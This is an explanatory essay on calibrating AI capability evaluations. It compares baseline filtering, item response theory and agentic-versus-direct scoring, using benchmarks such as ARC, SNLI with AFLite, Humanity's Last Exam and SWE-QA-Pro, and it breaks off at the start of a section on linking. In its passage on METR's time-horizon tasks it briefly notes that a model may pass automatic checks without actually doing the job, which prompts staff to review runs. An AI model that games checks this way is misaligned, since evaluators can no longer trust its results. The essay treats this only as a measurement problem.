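# Baseline filtering and item response theory in AI capability evaluations

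## What calibrating a capability evaluation means

A capability evaluation is a set of questions or tasks that researchers give to an AI model to find out what it can do. Published evaluations are usually called benchmarks. Developers quote benchmark results when they release a model, and some of those results also inform decisions about which safeguards the model needs. Calibrating an evaluation means working out how hard its questions are for the models that take it, and then using that information. Researchers disagree about how to use it. Some delete the questions that are too easy, others keep them and estimate the difficulty of each question, and a third group keeps every question but changes what the model may look at while it answers.

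### Items, scores and marks

An item is one question or task in a test. Test builders often write more items than they use. The candidate pool is all the items they wrote, and the retained set is what remains after they remove the ones that are too easy. Each answer gets a mark, and a model's score is usually the average mark.

That average carries an assumption. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, trace it to classical test theory, an early twentieth-century model in which an observed score φ is a true score θ plus some random error ε:

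φ = θ + ε

The error must average zero and be unrelated to the true score. In practice, testers who use this model treat every item as equally informative and take the mean. Jo and Wilson doubt that AI models meet the conditions on error, because rewording a question can shift an AI model's answers systematically. They describe a benchmark score as an inference about capability that depends on what the evaluator takes capability to be.

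How an item is scored depends on the kind of answer it needs. The simplest method is exact match, where a program compares the model's answer with a stored one. This suits multiple-choice and short-answer questions like those in Humanity's Last Exam, a deliberately very hard academic test that Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) describes. It can also work for questions about whole software projects if they are written as multiple-choice, as in *SWE-QA* (2026, not the older benchmark of the same name).

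If the answer is a piece of software, the evaluator can run it against a set of tests. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running series of measurements by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, takes most of its tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check whether the model succeeded. A model may find a way to pass such a check without doing the job, so METR staff review suspicious runs and correct the marks. They have also found that AI agents do substantially worse under holistic marking than under automatic marking.

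Neither method works well for a question that needs a paragraph of explanation. *SWE-QA-Pro* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 260 questions about code repositories (the folders that hold a software project's files), includes one about test coverage in a Python library called dwave-cloud-client. Test coverage measures how much of a project's code its automatic tests run. The model has to say where the coverage data goes between the test run and the outside service that reports it. The reference answer points to a settings file, .travis.yml, in which line 46 runs the tests under a tool that records coverage and line 49 sends the results to a service called Coveralls after the tests pass.

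Two correct answers to this could share very few words, so Lyu and colleagues use a language-model judge, a second model that marks the answer by comparing it with the reference. Their judge, GPT-5, gives between 1 and 10 marks for each of correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning, for a total between 5 and 50. It marks every answer three times, and they take the average. A fluent wrong answer can score well above the minimum. On the coverage question, GPT-4o focused on the wrong settings file and reported that it could find no upload command, but it still got 22, with 14 marks from relevance and clarity and only 2 from correctness. A much smaller model that Lyu and colleagues had trained for this kind of work found the right lines and got 50.

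In *Code-QA-Bench*, another set of repository questions, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) do not score clarity or reasoning. Their judge gives up to 5 points each for accuracy, completeness and specificity, and they divide the total by 15. They argue that for comparing models or conditions, a judge's consistency matters more than getting the absolute level right. This seems correct as long as the marking scheme doesn't favour one side of the comparison. Scoring specificity might favour the condition with the repository open, where every model they tested averaged at least 4.78 out of 5 on it, since an agent that has been reading files tends to name them.

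### Direct answering and the agentic condition

In direct answering, a model answers the coverage question in one turn, with no tools and no access to the repository, so it can't open .travis.yml. It may still guess that the project records coverage during the test run and uploads it to a service such as Coveralls, since Python projects commonly do this, and that guess would probably earn some marks. If the project were famous, the model might even have memorized the file during training.

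In the agentic condition, Lyu and colleagues give the same model up to 25 turns and tools to search for keywords, view parts of files and run read-only commands. On the coverage question, the model might list the project's files, notice two settings files that mention coverage tools, open each, and find the upload command in only one. It then writes its answer and cites the relevant lines.

The scaffold is the software that gives the model its tools, prompts and turn limits. A result in the agentic condition depends on both the model and the scaffold, so a poor scaffold can make a good model look weak. METR tries to limit this by using a small development set to choose a scaffold for each model and fix spurious failures before the real runs.

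The agentic gap is a model's score in the agentic condition minus its score when answering directly. If a test has N items, and a model gets mark aᵢ as an agent and dᵢ directly on item i, then:

gap = (1/N) × Σ (aᵢ − dᵢ)

On SWE-QA-Pro, Lyu and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 40.67 as an agent and 27.69 when it answers directly, a gap of 12.98 points. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scores 23.73 as an agent and 24.32 directly, a slightly negative gap, since tools only help a model that can use them. The gap is an average over a particular set of items, so changing the items can change the gap even when the model, scaffold and judge stay the same.

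### Why difficulty has to be measured

An item that every model passes or every model fails gives no information about which model is better, because it adds the same amount to every score. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, gave eight safety benchmarks to as many as 192 models and dropped the items on which all the models got the same mark, along with unanswered ones, which reduced the collection from 5,255 items to 5,067. When most of a test is too easy for the models taking it, their scores bunch up near the maximum, which is called a ceiling effect. A floor effect occurs when most of the test is too hard and scores bunch up near the minimum.

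Models now often score at or near the maximum on capability evaluations. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 78.5%. A perfect score does not show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test. OpenAI also built a new set from flaws dating from June to August 2026, on which Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. Difficulty may not explain the whole drop, since OpenAI built the new set out of concern that the models had already seen the older flaws.

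Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found signs of saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. By saturation they mean that the top models' scores are close to the highest yet seen and statistically indistinguishable. Their index is exp(−R²), where R is the difference between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that difference. A value near 1 indicates saturation. OpenAI lists six models between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 difficult science questions. Those scores give an index of about 0.93, in the highest band. Whether a test counts as saturated depends partly on how much noise the analyst assumes. By default, the index treats a test of n items as if it had only √n, and counting all 198 questions lowers the GPQA Diamond result to about 0.34.

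Humanity's Last Exam is a good example of a floor effect. The best model its makers tested at launch scored 8.3%, which left little room to separate it from the rest. By February 2026 the top score was 48.4%, according to Live Science. Akhtar and colleagues call it "stagnation" when scores bunch at a low level, and they note that such a test can become useful again when a new kind of model arrives.

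Ceilings and floors also affect the agentic gap. A model that already gets 95% by answering directly can gain at most 5 points from tools, however useful the tools are. *SimGuide* (2026), a study of ways to describe a user's preferences to an AI agent, reports a related result. Its benchmark detected all five of the tested differences between conditions with Llama 3.3 70B, three with GPT-4o, and two with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5.

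A saturated item can still be useful. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used only transcripts, the full records of how models worked, from items the models had answered correctly. A judge compared these transcripts in pairs, and the resulting predictions of ability on harder items had about a fifth of the error of a baseline that gave every model the same estimate. Although the method did badly on the first reasoning models of early 2025, the result suggests that transcripts retain some information about ability when scores no longer distinguish between models.

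Test builders don't seem to be very good at judging the difficulty of items as they write them, instead of calibrating them afterward. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of GPQA Diamond questions from the answers of 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to those estimates, according to *New Report*, a summary by NIST, the US standards agency that published the work.

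Human working time is a better guide to difficulty, but an uneven one. METR uses it to define a model's time horizon, the task length (in human expert working time) at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. It is safer to estimate difficulty from how models respond to the tasks.

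### What the score is for

Whether an easy item is worth keeping depends on how people will use the score. If they only want to rank models, they can save money by dropping every item that all the models pass, because this doesn't change the order by average score.

An evaluator may instead want to estimate performance on a defined population of tasks, such as the share of developers' everyday questions about code that a model would answer correctly. This test should include easy questions in proportion to how often developers ask them. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the test questions are only a sample of that population, so two models can differ clearly in benchmark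 accuracy without differing clearly in generalized accuracy. Deleting easy questions changes the population that the sample represents, so a score on the remaining questions may be a good estimate of performance on hard questions but a poor one for questions in general.

The remaining use is to check whether a model has reached a threshold, a fixed level of capability such as one that triggers stronger safeguards. The hard items matter most for this purpose. As long as no model could do the long tasks in METR's collection, those failures put an upper bound on what models could do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes the loss of that bound, with Claude Opus 4.6 at an estimated time horizon of 12 hours and an upper confidence limit of 60 hours. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.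 Its November update added far longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported. Even so, the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

### Three positions and a question

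Baseline filtering removes the items that a weak baseline answers well. A weak baseline is a solver that should fail if the item tests what it is meant to test. Item response theory keeps the items and uses many models' responses to estimate each item's difficulty and each model's capability. In a third approach, Zhang and colleagues keep every question, run it under several conditions, with and without access to the repository, and measure the effect of access as the difference between scores.

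Lyu and colleagues used baseline filtering, removing questions that three strong models answered well without the repository. They interpret the large gap between agentic and direct-answering scores on the remaining questions as confirmation that those questions require exploring the code. That may be true, but they chose the questions partly because direct answers to them were poor, and the direct-answering score is half of the comparison. It is therefore unclear what the gap measures when test builders remove items that models can answer directly.

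## The case for removing questions that a weak baseline can answer

Lyu and colleagues followed an established practice when they removed questions that models could answer without the repository. The main argument for it is that a model may answer an easy question without using the ability the test is meant to measure. Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) made this argument about school science exams in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*. These exams are written for children, and a child who picks the right option has probably understood some science, but a computer program can often pick it by matching words. If enough questions are like this, simple programs score well, researchers spend their time refining those programs, and progress on the easy questions looks like progress on all of them.

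Clark and colleagues' own collection shows how big the problem can be. It has 7,787 multiple-choice questions, mostly from exams for children aged about 8 to 13. They tried two simple programs on the questions, one that searches web text and one that counts which words tend to occur together. Their results imply that each program gets about half of the test questions right, compared with a quarter for guessing.

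Memorized answers are a similar problem. In a test of how well a model reads a repository, the model earns the same marks for remembering an answer from training as for finding it in the code. Deleting the questions that a model can answer without the code removes those it has memorized, along with any it can guess from general knowledge.

Filtering can also restore headroom, meaning room for scores to rise. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built *Humanity's Last Exam* because leading models had scored above 90% on MMLU, an older test of many academic subjects. Suppose two models score 95% and 97% on 1,000 items, and both pass the same 900. On the other 100 items they score 50% and 70%, so deleting the 900 widens the difference from 2 points to 20. The models stay in the same order, though, and the main benefit comes from replacing the deleted items with harder ones.

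The last argument is that filtering saves money and time. People who can check a graduate-level question are expensive, and a model can screen questions before reviewers see them. Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam made over 70,000 attempts to get a question past the screening models. About 13,000 questions got through and went to reviewers with graduate degrees. Some attempts were presumably rewordings of the same question, but the screen still saved the reviewers a lot of reading.

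### Three solvers that people call a baseline

Researchers use "baseline" to mean a simple algorithm, a weaker model, or a strong model denied the materials, so what a failure shows about an item depends on which kind of baseline failed.

A simple algorithm follows a known procedure, so its failure on a question shows little more than that this procedure doesn't answer it. If a search program gets a science question wrong, simple matching didn't find the answer in its collection of text, but the answer may still be there. Clark and colleagues also released a collection of 14 million science sentences, and they estimate from a sample that it mentions relevant knowledge for about 95% of the questions that both of their programs got wrong. In *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset*, Boratko, Padigela and colleagues (2018) likewise found that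 simple search returned irrelevant sentences even though the collection often contained enough text to support the answer. A better search program might therefore solve some of these questions without much reasoning.

When a weaker model fails an item, the item was too hard for that model on that attempt, but the reason is much less clear. The model may have lacked a fact or made a calculation error, or the answer key may be wrong. Success is also ambiguous, because the model may have used the ability the test is meant to measure rather than a shortcut. This kind of filter selects for difficulty, so it will delete easy items that have no shortcut.

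Denying materials to a strong model is the most informative of these for testing whether an item needs the materials. SNLI, a large language dataset, gives pairs of sentences and asks whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) trained RoBERTa, one of the best language models of the time, with the first sentence hidden. It still chose the right label 72.0% of the time, because the people who wrote the second sentences had left clues in their choice of words.

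MMMU-Pro, a test of questions about images, also removed questions that models could answer without seeing the images. Lyu and colleagues did the same for questions about code that models could answer without the repository. But failing without the materials doesn't show that a model would succeed with them. If the answer key is wrong, a model will fail even with the repository.

### The ARC Challenge set

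Clark and colleagues used simple algorithms, including a program that searches 280 gigabytes of web text. For each answer option, the program queries a search engine with the question and the option together. It records the engine's score for the best matching sentence that shares at least one meaningful word with the question and one with the option, then picks the option with the highest score.

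The other program uses pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words or phrases x and y appear near each other with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here p(x, y) is the probability that x and y occur together within a window of ten words, and p(x) p(y) is what that probability would be if x and y occurred independently. The program pairs every phrase in the question with every phrase in an option, averages the PMI over the pairs, and picks the option with the highest average.

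Both programs correctly answer an exam question about which property of air a barometer measures, because the web text has several sentences stating that barometers measure air pressure, and the words "barometer" and "pressure" occur together unusually often. They get another question wrong, which asks which property of a mineral a person can determine just by looking at it, with luster, mass, weight and hardness as the options. No sentence in the text states that luster can be determined this way, and "mineral" is strongly associated with some of the wrong options.

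Clark and colleagues put a question in the Challenge Set only if both programs failed on it. This left 2,590 questions, a third of the collection, and the other 5,197 became the Easy Set. Because the rule doesn't account for lucky guesses, the Easy Set probably includes many questions that neither program could really solve. If two programs guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 44% of questions.

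Clark and colleagues then tested seven other systems, including neural networks that did well on other language tests. On the Challenge Set, these scored between 20% and 27%, and none did significantly better than the 25% expected from guessing. On the Easy Set, most scored between 50% and 63%. They took this as a sign of how difficult the Challenge Set is, but they attributed part of the difficulty to how the systems worked. Nearly all of the systems began with a simple search, so they shared the weakness that the filter had selected for.

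The Challenge Set questions don't seem to be much harder by school standards. Eighth-grade questions make up 41.4% of the Challenge Set and 41.2% of the Easy Set, and most other grades are similar. The filter selected questions that were difficult for a certain type of program. Even so, the set has stayed in use for years, and *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) compares language models on it.

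### From replacing wrong answers to AFLite

Deleting a question is wasteful if only its answer options are at fault, because those can be replaced. SWAG, a 2018 test of common sense, describes the start of an everyday scene and offers four ways it might continue. To build it, Zellers and colleagues used a language model to write far more wrong endings than they needed. They trained another model to pick out the real ending, replaced the wrong endings that it easily rejected, retrained it and repeated the process. This method is called adversarial filtering. HellaSwag, from 2019, applied it with stronger models.

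Le Bras and colleagues see some drawbacks in this approach. Dataset builders need a way to produce new wrong answers, which isn't available for many datasets. A model may also learn to tell machine-written endings from human ones, which is another shortcut. And retraining a large model in every round takes a lot of computation.

AFLite avoids these problems by going back to deletion. Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced it to build WinoGrande, a large set of sentences in which the solver has to decide which of two things a blank refers to. Le Bras and colleagues then studied the method in detail. On SNLI it works like this:

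1. Train RoBERTa on a random tenth of the data, then set that tenth aside. Use the trained model to turn every remaining item into a list of numbers, its representation. These representations stay fixed from here on.
2. Split the remaining items at random into a training part of 50,000 and a held-out part. Do this 64 times.
3. For each split, train a weak classifier on the training part and have it predict the labels of the held-out items. The classifier is linear, so it can only add up the numbers in the representation with different weights.
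4. Give each item a predictability score, which is the number of correct predictions of its label divided by the number of times it was in the held-out part.
5. Delete the 10,000 items with the highest scores, as long as each score is at least 0.75.
6. Go back to step 2 with the items that are left. Stop when fewer than 10,000 items reach the cut-off.

The weak baseline is a very simple model that takes a strong model's representation of each item as input. If it can predict an item's label after training on other items, the item probably shares some regular pattern with them. This test doesn't require knowing the pattern beforehand, which is an advantage over methods that look for a known clue.

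Repeating the steps matters because each deletion changes what the next classifiers can learn. Le Bras and colleagues compared AFLite with a single round of deletion that used one model and left the same number of items. RoBERTa scored 72.1% after the single round and 62.6% after AFLite.

They also tested the method on artificial data to which they had added known shortcuts. The task was to tell apart points in concentric circles, which a linear classifier can't do, but three-quarters of the points had extra features that revealed the answer. A good filter should lower the score of a classifier that relies on those features much more than the score of one that can learn the circles themselves. In the version with the widest separation between circles, the linear classifier fell from 83.5% before filtering to 50.7% after, which is about chance. A more flexible classifier, which could learn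 the circles, fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%.

### What happened to the scores

Real datasets are harder to interpret, because nobody knows exactly which items have shortcuts. Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI from 550,000 training items to 92,000, and ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, to 40% of its original size. Filtering leaves less data to train on, so they also trained models on random subsets of the same size for comparison.

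| Who took the test | Full data (%) | Random subset (%) | After AFLite (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa on SNLI | 92.6 | 88.3 | 62.6 |
| RoBERTa on SNLI, first sentence hidden | 72.0 | 70.4 | 48.5 |
| People on SNLI | 88.1 | 88.1 | 77.8 |
| EfficientNet-B7, an image model, on ImageNet | 84.4 | 78.8 | 63.5 |

The drops of 30 points on SNLI and 21 on ImageNet are much larger than the drops from having less data. RoBERTa's scores on two other language datasets also fell, from above 90% to 66.2% and 77.7%. The score with the first sentence hidden is perhaps the best evidence that the filter worked as intended, since that score can only come from clues in the second sentence.

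But the human score also fell by 10 points. If AFLite had deleted only items that could be solved by shortcuts, that score should have stayed about the same. Le Bras and colleagues accept that it may have deleted some items that were just easy. One deleted pair describes a man in a green apron smiling behind a food stand, followed by "A man smiles." The second sentence follows very easily from the first, without any trick.

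A filter can also keep mislabeled items, since a classifier has trouble predicting a wrong label. In one pair that survived, the first sentence describes an older gentleman speaking at a podium and the second describes a man giving a speech. The official answer is that the second neither follows from the first nor contradicts it, but many people would disagree. Some of the fall in scores, for both models and people, may come from pairs like this one.

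The size of the fall also depends on which model supplies the representation. When Le Bras and colleagues used an older, weaker model, RoBERTa lost 13.7 points instead of 30.

Their other evidence is about generalization. If the deleted items taught models to rely on shortcuts, a model trained on the rest should do better on tests where the shortcuts don't work. HANS is one such test. Some of its sentence pairs share most of their words although the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. For this experiment, they used a milder filter that kept 182,000 SNLI items. RoBERTa scored 94.1% on the word-overlap cases after training on these items, compared with 88.4% after training on all 550,000 and 56.6% after training on a random 182,000. On a harder group of HANS cases, the scores were 46.3%, 28.2% and 19.6%, in the same order.

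The results elsewhere were weaker. On two other sets of language tests, the model trained on filtered data mostly scored within two or three points of the one trained on all the data, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, training on the filtered images was only slightly better than training on a random subset, and much worse than training on all of ImageNet. EfficientNet-B7 scored 10.4%, 8.5% and 20.6% respectively.

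The HANS results are good evidence that many of the deleted items rewarded a shortcut. But they are about training, and a test builder wants to know whether a score on the filtered test predicts a model's abilities better than a score on the full test. Le Bras and colleagues didn't measure that directly.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Recent test builders mostly use other language models as the baseline. Before submitting a question to Humanity's Last Exam, a contributor had to test it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no image. If the question needed an exact answer, every model had to get it wrong. If it was multiple-choice, one model could get it right, to allow for a lucky guess. Elsewhere in the paper, Phan and colleagues describe the multiple-choice rule as the models doing worse on average than random guessing. These models were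 among the best at the time, and were weak only compared with the future models the test was meant for.

According to Scale AI, which built the test with the Center for AI Safety, the organizers had 2,700 public questions after two rounds of human review and cut them to 2,500 after public feedback and a check for answers that were easy to look up. For this check, they looked for questions that a model got right with a search tool and wrong without one, and removed those whose answers a person could easily find on the web. This is almost the reverse of what Lyu and colleagues did, since it removes questions that become easy when the model has more access.

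The first scores Phan and colleagues report range from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, which came out just after the test and answered only the questions without images. They describe the low scores as "partially by design". The screening models should have scored close to zero, but o1 got 8.0%, because models can guess and don't give the same answer every time. Phan and colleagues chose not to keep deleting questions until these scores disappeared. They warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

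Scores from later models are more useful evidence, because those models weren't used to choose the questions. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that a model would pass 50% by the end of 2025. In February 2026, Live Science reported a top score of 48.4%, just short of that. The filter had left room for scores to rise, and models used up a lot of it in about a year. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, replaced the test in its main index with HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. It also removed saturated questions from another of its tests and added new ones. Its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, now lists the original Humanity's Last Exam as a legacy evaluation.

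Faulty questions are a bigger risk here than in SNLI, because few people can check the answers. Reviewers didn't have to verify a full solution if doing so would take more than five minutes. After later audits, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers, and with about 18% in a sample from biology, chemistry and health. They consider this normal for tests at this level, but it means a model may fail a question because the question or its listed answer is faulty.

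### ARCH-B

*ARCH-B* (Parikh and García del Castillo y López, September 2026) tests whether a model can recognize the same building in different kinds of picture, for example by choosing the photograph that matches a floor plan. A program generated 2,200 four-option questions, 200 for each of 11 types. The researchers gave them to Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pixtral Large and GPT-4.1, and kept the 1,013 that at most two of the four models answered correctly.

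Two researchers then checked every question they considered for the final test. They rejected questions with duplicate images or the wrong type of image, and any that either of them thought unsolvable. Only 354 made it into the test. The proportion that survived was lowest among the questions that had looked hardest:

| Screening models that got it right | Questions sent to review | Questions in the final test | Share kept |
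|---|---|---|---|
| None | 147 | 33 | 22% |
| One | 256 | 77 | 30% |
| Two | 610 | 244 | 40% |

Faults may not explain the whole pattern, because the researchers knew which of these groups each question came from and were also balancing the question types. Still, we would expect this pattern if questions that every model gets wrong are more often faulty. Screening with models saved the researchers from reading 1,187 questions, but it probably left them with a pool that had a higher proportion of faulty ones. A builder who filters this way and skips the manual check could end up with a test that is hard mainly because it's faulty.

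The finished test separates models well. Parikh and García del Castillo y López gave it to 25 models, whose scores ranged from 10.45% to 83.90%, although some of the low scores came partly from answers in the wrong format. The models never all passed or all failed the same question. Models not used in the screening also tended to do badly on the same questions. People without architectural training averaged 35.35%.

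The cut-off of two correct answers out of four is a crude measure of how easy a question is. A single correct answer, which was enough to exclude an exact-match question from *Humanity's Last Exam*, is even cruder. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested models on questions that are easy for people. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to answer four closely related questions correctly every time. A filter that asks each model once would have removed nearly all of these questions as too easy, including many that the models can't answer reliably.

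## The case for item response theory

A baseline filter reduces each item's difficulty to a yes-or-no decision, usually based on the answers of a few models. Item response theory (IRT) uses the same kind of data, a record of who got which items right, but places every item's difficulty and every test-taker's ability on one scale. Psychometricians developed it for human exams, and it has an important role in the SAT, the GRE and the TOEFL (Lalor, Wu and Yu, 2016, *Building an Evaluation Scale using Item Response Theory*).

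### The formulas

The simplest version is the Rasch model:

P = σ(θ − b)

P is the probability that a test-taker gets an item right, θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, and b is the item's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and to 88% when it is two units above. It falls to 27% when ability is one unit below difficulty and to 12% when it is two units below.

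The Rasch model treats all items as equally good at telling test-takers apart. The two-parameter model drops this assumption by adding a discrimination, a:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

If a is 2, a test-taker one unit above the item's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, and one who is a unit below it succeeds 12% of the time. If a is 0.5, those chances are 62% and 38%, so the item is much less useful for telling who is stronger.

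On multiple-choice items, even a very weak test-taker sometimes guesses correctly. The three-parameter model therefore adds a guessing parameter, c, which is the lowest the probability can go:

P = c + (1 − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

With four options, c is often around 0.25, so a test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds about 62.5% of the time. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also includes a highest possible probability of success, d, called feasibility. A question that is ambiguous or has a wrong answer key may have a d well below 1, because even the best models often fail it.

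An analyst can treat Claude answering directly and Claude working as an agent as two separate test-takers and estimate an ability for each. The agentic gap is then a difference in ability rather than in score.

### A constant ability gap with a changing score gap

Suppose the Rasch model holds, a model has ability 0 when it answers directly, and the same model has ability 1.5 as an agent. These are its chances of success on four items:

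| Item difficulty | Direct answering (%) | Agentic condition (%) | Score gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88 | 97 | 9 |
| 0 | 50 | 82 | 32 |
| 2 | 12 | 38 | 26 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 6 |

The ability gap is 1.5 in every row, so the agent's odds of success are always about 4.5 (e^1.5) times the direct-answering odds. But the score gap is small on the easiest item, where direct answering already does well, and on the hardest, where even the agent nearly always fails. The score gap would be largest, at 36 points, on an item of difficulty 0.75, halfway between the two abilities.

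So making a test harder can widen or narrow the score gap. A test with equal numbers of these four kinds of item would show a gap of 18 points. Removing the items of difficulty −2 raises the gap to 21 points, and also removing those of difficulty 0 lowers it to 16. Someone who saw only the first change might conclude that the remaining items depend more on tools, but in this example tools raise ability by the same amount on every item. The effect of difficulty on the score gap is probably the best reason to report the agentic gap as a difference in ability, provided that a single ability describes each condition well.

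### Estimating abilities and difficulties together

Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties in advance, so the analyst estimates them together from a table of marks, with a row for each test-taker and a column for each item. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the log of the probability of that mark is:

y × log P + (1 − y) × log(1 − P)

A computer adds this up over all the marks and looks for the abilities and difficulties that maximize the total. Items that only strong models pass get a high difficulty, and models that pass such items get a high ability. Empty cells drop out of the sum, so the models don't all have to take the same items.

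Estimating a single best value for every ability and item property at once can go wrong when some test-takers have few marks. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, explain that the formula depends only on θ − b, so an error in an agent's estimated ability can distort the estimated difficulties of the tasks it attempted. The usual remedy is to average over many plausible abilities. Lalor and colleagues do this by assuming that abilities follow a normal distribution while they estimate the item properties, then estimating each person's ability. Krsteski and Meyer use variational inference, a faster approximation that gives each ability and difficulty a mean and a spread.

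The analyst also has to fix the scale. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves each θ − b unchanged, so the marks can't determine where zero should be. In the two-parameter model, the unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every discrimination gives the same probabilities. Krsteski and Meyer set the average ability to zero. Lalor and colleagues set the mean ability of their human test-takers to 0 and the standard deviation to 1, so an ability of 1.2 is 1.2 standard deviations above the average person's. An ability gap of 1.5 doesn't depend on where zero is, but it can only be compared with another gap measured in the same units.

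Ge and colleagues, whose work on agents comes later in this section, credit Lalor and colleagues with the first use of IRT in language processing. They took 180 sentence pairs from SNLI, half of them pairs on which all five of the original annotators had agreed and half on which four of the five had. About 1,000 online workers labeled each half. The answers suggested that recognizing each of the three labels was a separate ability, so they made a separate scale for each. Then they tested an early neural network:

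| Sentence pairs | Accuracy (%) | Ability | Percentile among the workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, easier half | 87.9 | 1.54 | 94 |
| Contradiction, harder half | 78.9 | 1.78 | 96 |
| Neutral, easier half | 88.0 | 0.42 | 66 |
| Neutral, harder half | 83.0 | 0.44 | 67 |
| Entailment, easier half | 96.5 | −0.13 | 45 |

The network's accuracy fell by 9 points on the harder contradictions and 5 on the harder neutral pairs, while its estimated ability barely changed. On entailment, it had its highest accuracy but its lowest estimated ability, because the workers also found those pairs very easy. The accuracies come from a larger set of SNLI pairs of the same kinds. Comparing the two halves assumes that the two groups of workers had about equal ability, since each group set the zero of its own scale.

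### Information and the argument against filtering

IRT also gives a measure of how much an item helps to locate a test-taker. In the two-parameter model, the information from one item is:

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

P(1 − P) is largest, at 0.25, when P is one half, so an item is most informative about test-takers whose ability is close to its difficulty. Information adds up over items, and the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. Under the Rasch model, where a is 1, 100 items of difficulty 0 give a standard error of 0.2 for a test-taker of ability 0. With 100 items of difficulty 4, the standard error is 0.75, and the evaluator would need about 1,400 such items to reduce it to 0.2.

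High discrimination makes an item more informative, but over a narrower range of abilities. An item with a discrimination of 2 gives four times as much information as a Rasch item when its difficulty matches the ability being measured. When difficulty and ability are two units apart, it gives less than the Rasch item.

This counts against baseline filtering, which permanently removes most items below about the filter model's ability. If the filter model has ability 0 and one correct answer is enough to remove an item, the filter deletes about 88% of the items of difficulty −2. Those items are the most informative for a model of ability −2, for which an item of difficulty 2 gives only a fourteenth as much information. The remaining items will show that this model is weak but not how weak, and they will do little to distinguish it from similar models. Weak test-takers still matter in 2026,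 because developers keep releasing small models and because models perform weakly on many tests when they answer directly.

The filter also deletes some items that are useful for measuring stronger models. A filter model of ability 0 passes about 12% of items of difficulty 2, so the filter removes that 12%, although those items would be among the most informative for a later model of ability 2. And if the filter removes most of the items that older models could pass, fewer items remain for comparing old models with new ones.

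The information formula also supports filtering out easy items for some tests. A Rasch item gives less than a fifth of its maximum information when a model's ability is three units above the item's difficulty, so an evaluator who only wants to compare very strong models loses little by leaving such items out. The evaluator can still keep them in the collection for testing weaker models or for other purposes.

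People who use IRT also delete items, but for other reasons. Lalor and colleagues kept 124 of their 180 pairs. They removed six after reading them, including one that treated "soccer players" and "football players" as a contradiction, which would confuse people outside the US. They removed the other 50 because the responses didn't fit the model or because the chance of a correct answer hardly changed with ability.

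IRT can also help find faulty items, which a filter tends to keep because models fail them. *Evaluation Examples are not Equally Informative* (Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues, 2021) presents a leaderboard that estimates each model's skill and each item's difficulty, and shows that it can help identify annotation errors. Zhou and colleagues found low feasibility among items in GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA, another science test, and suspect that vague or underspecified questions are the cause.

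Krsteski and Meyer compared the difficulty that IRT estimated for a task with the difficulty they predicted from its description. They predicted that one software task would be about average, but its estimated difficulty was nearly 1.5 standard deviations above average, and only 9% of attempts succeeded. OpenAI had already flagged the task in an audit because its description left out necessary information. In the same audit, OpenAI discussed another task as an example of contamination, meaning that models had probably seen it in training, and that task turned out easier than predicted. These are only two examples, but both differences were in the expected direction.

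### Comparing models that took different items

Two scores are hard to compare if they come from different tests. Linking solves this by using items or test-takers that the tests share.

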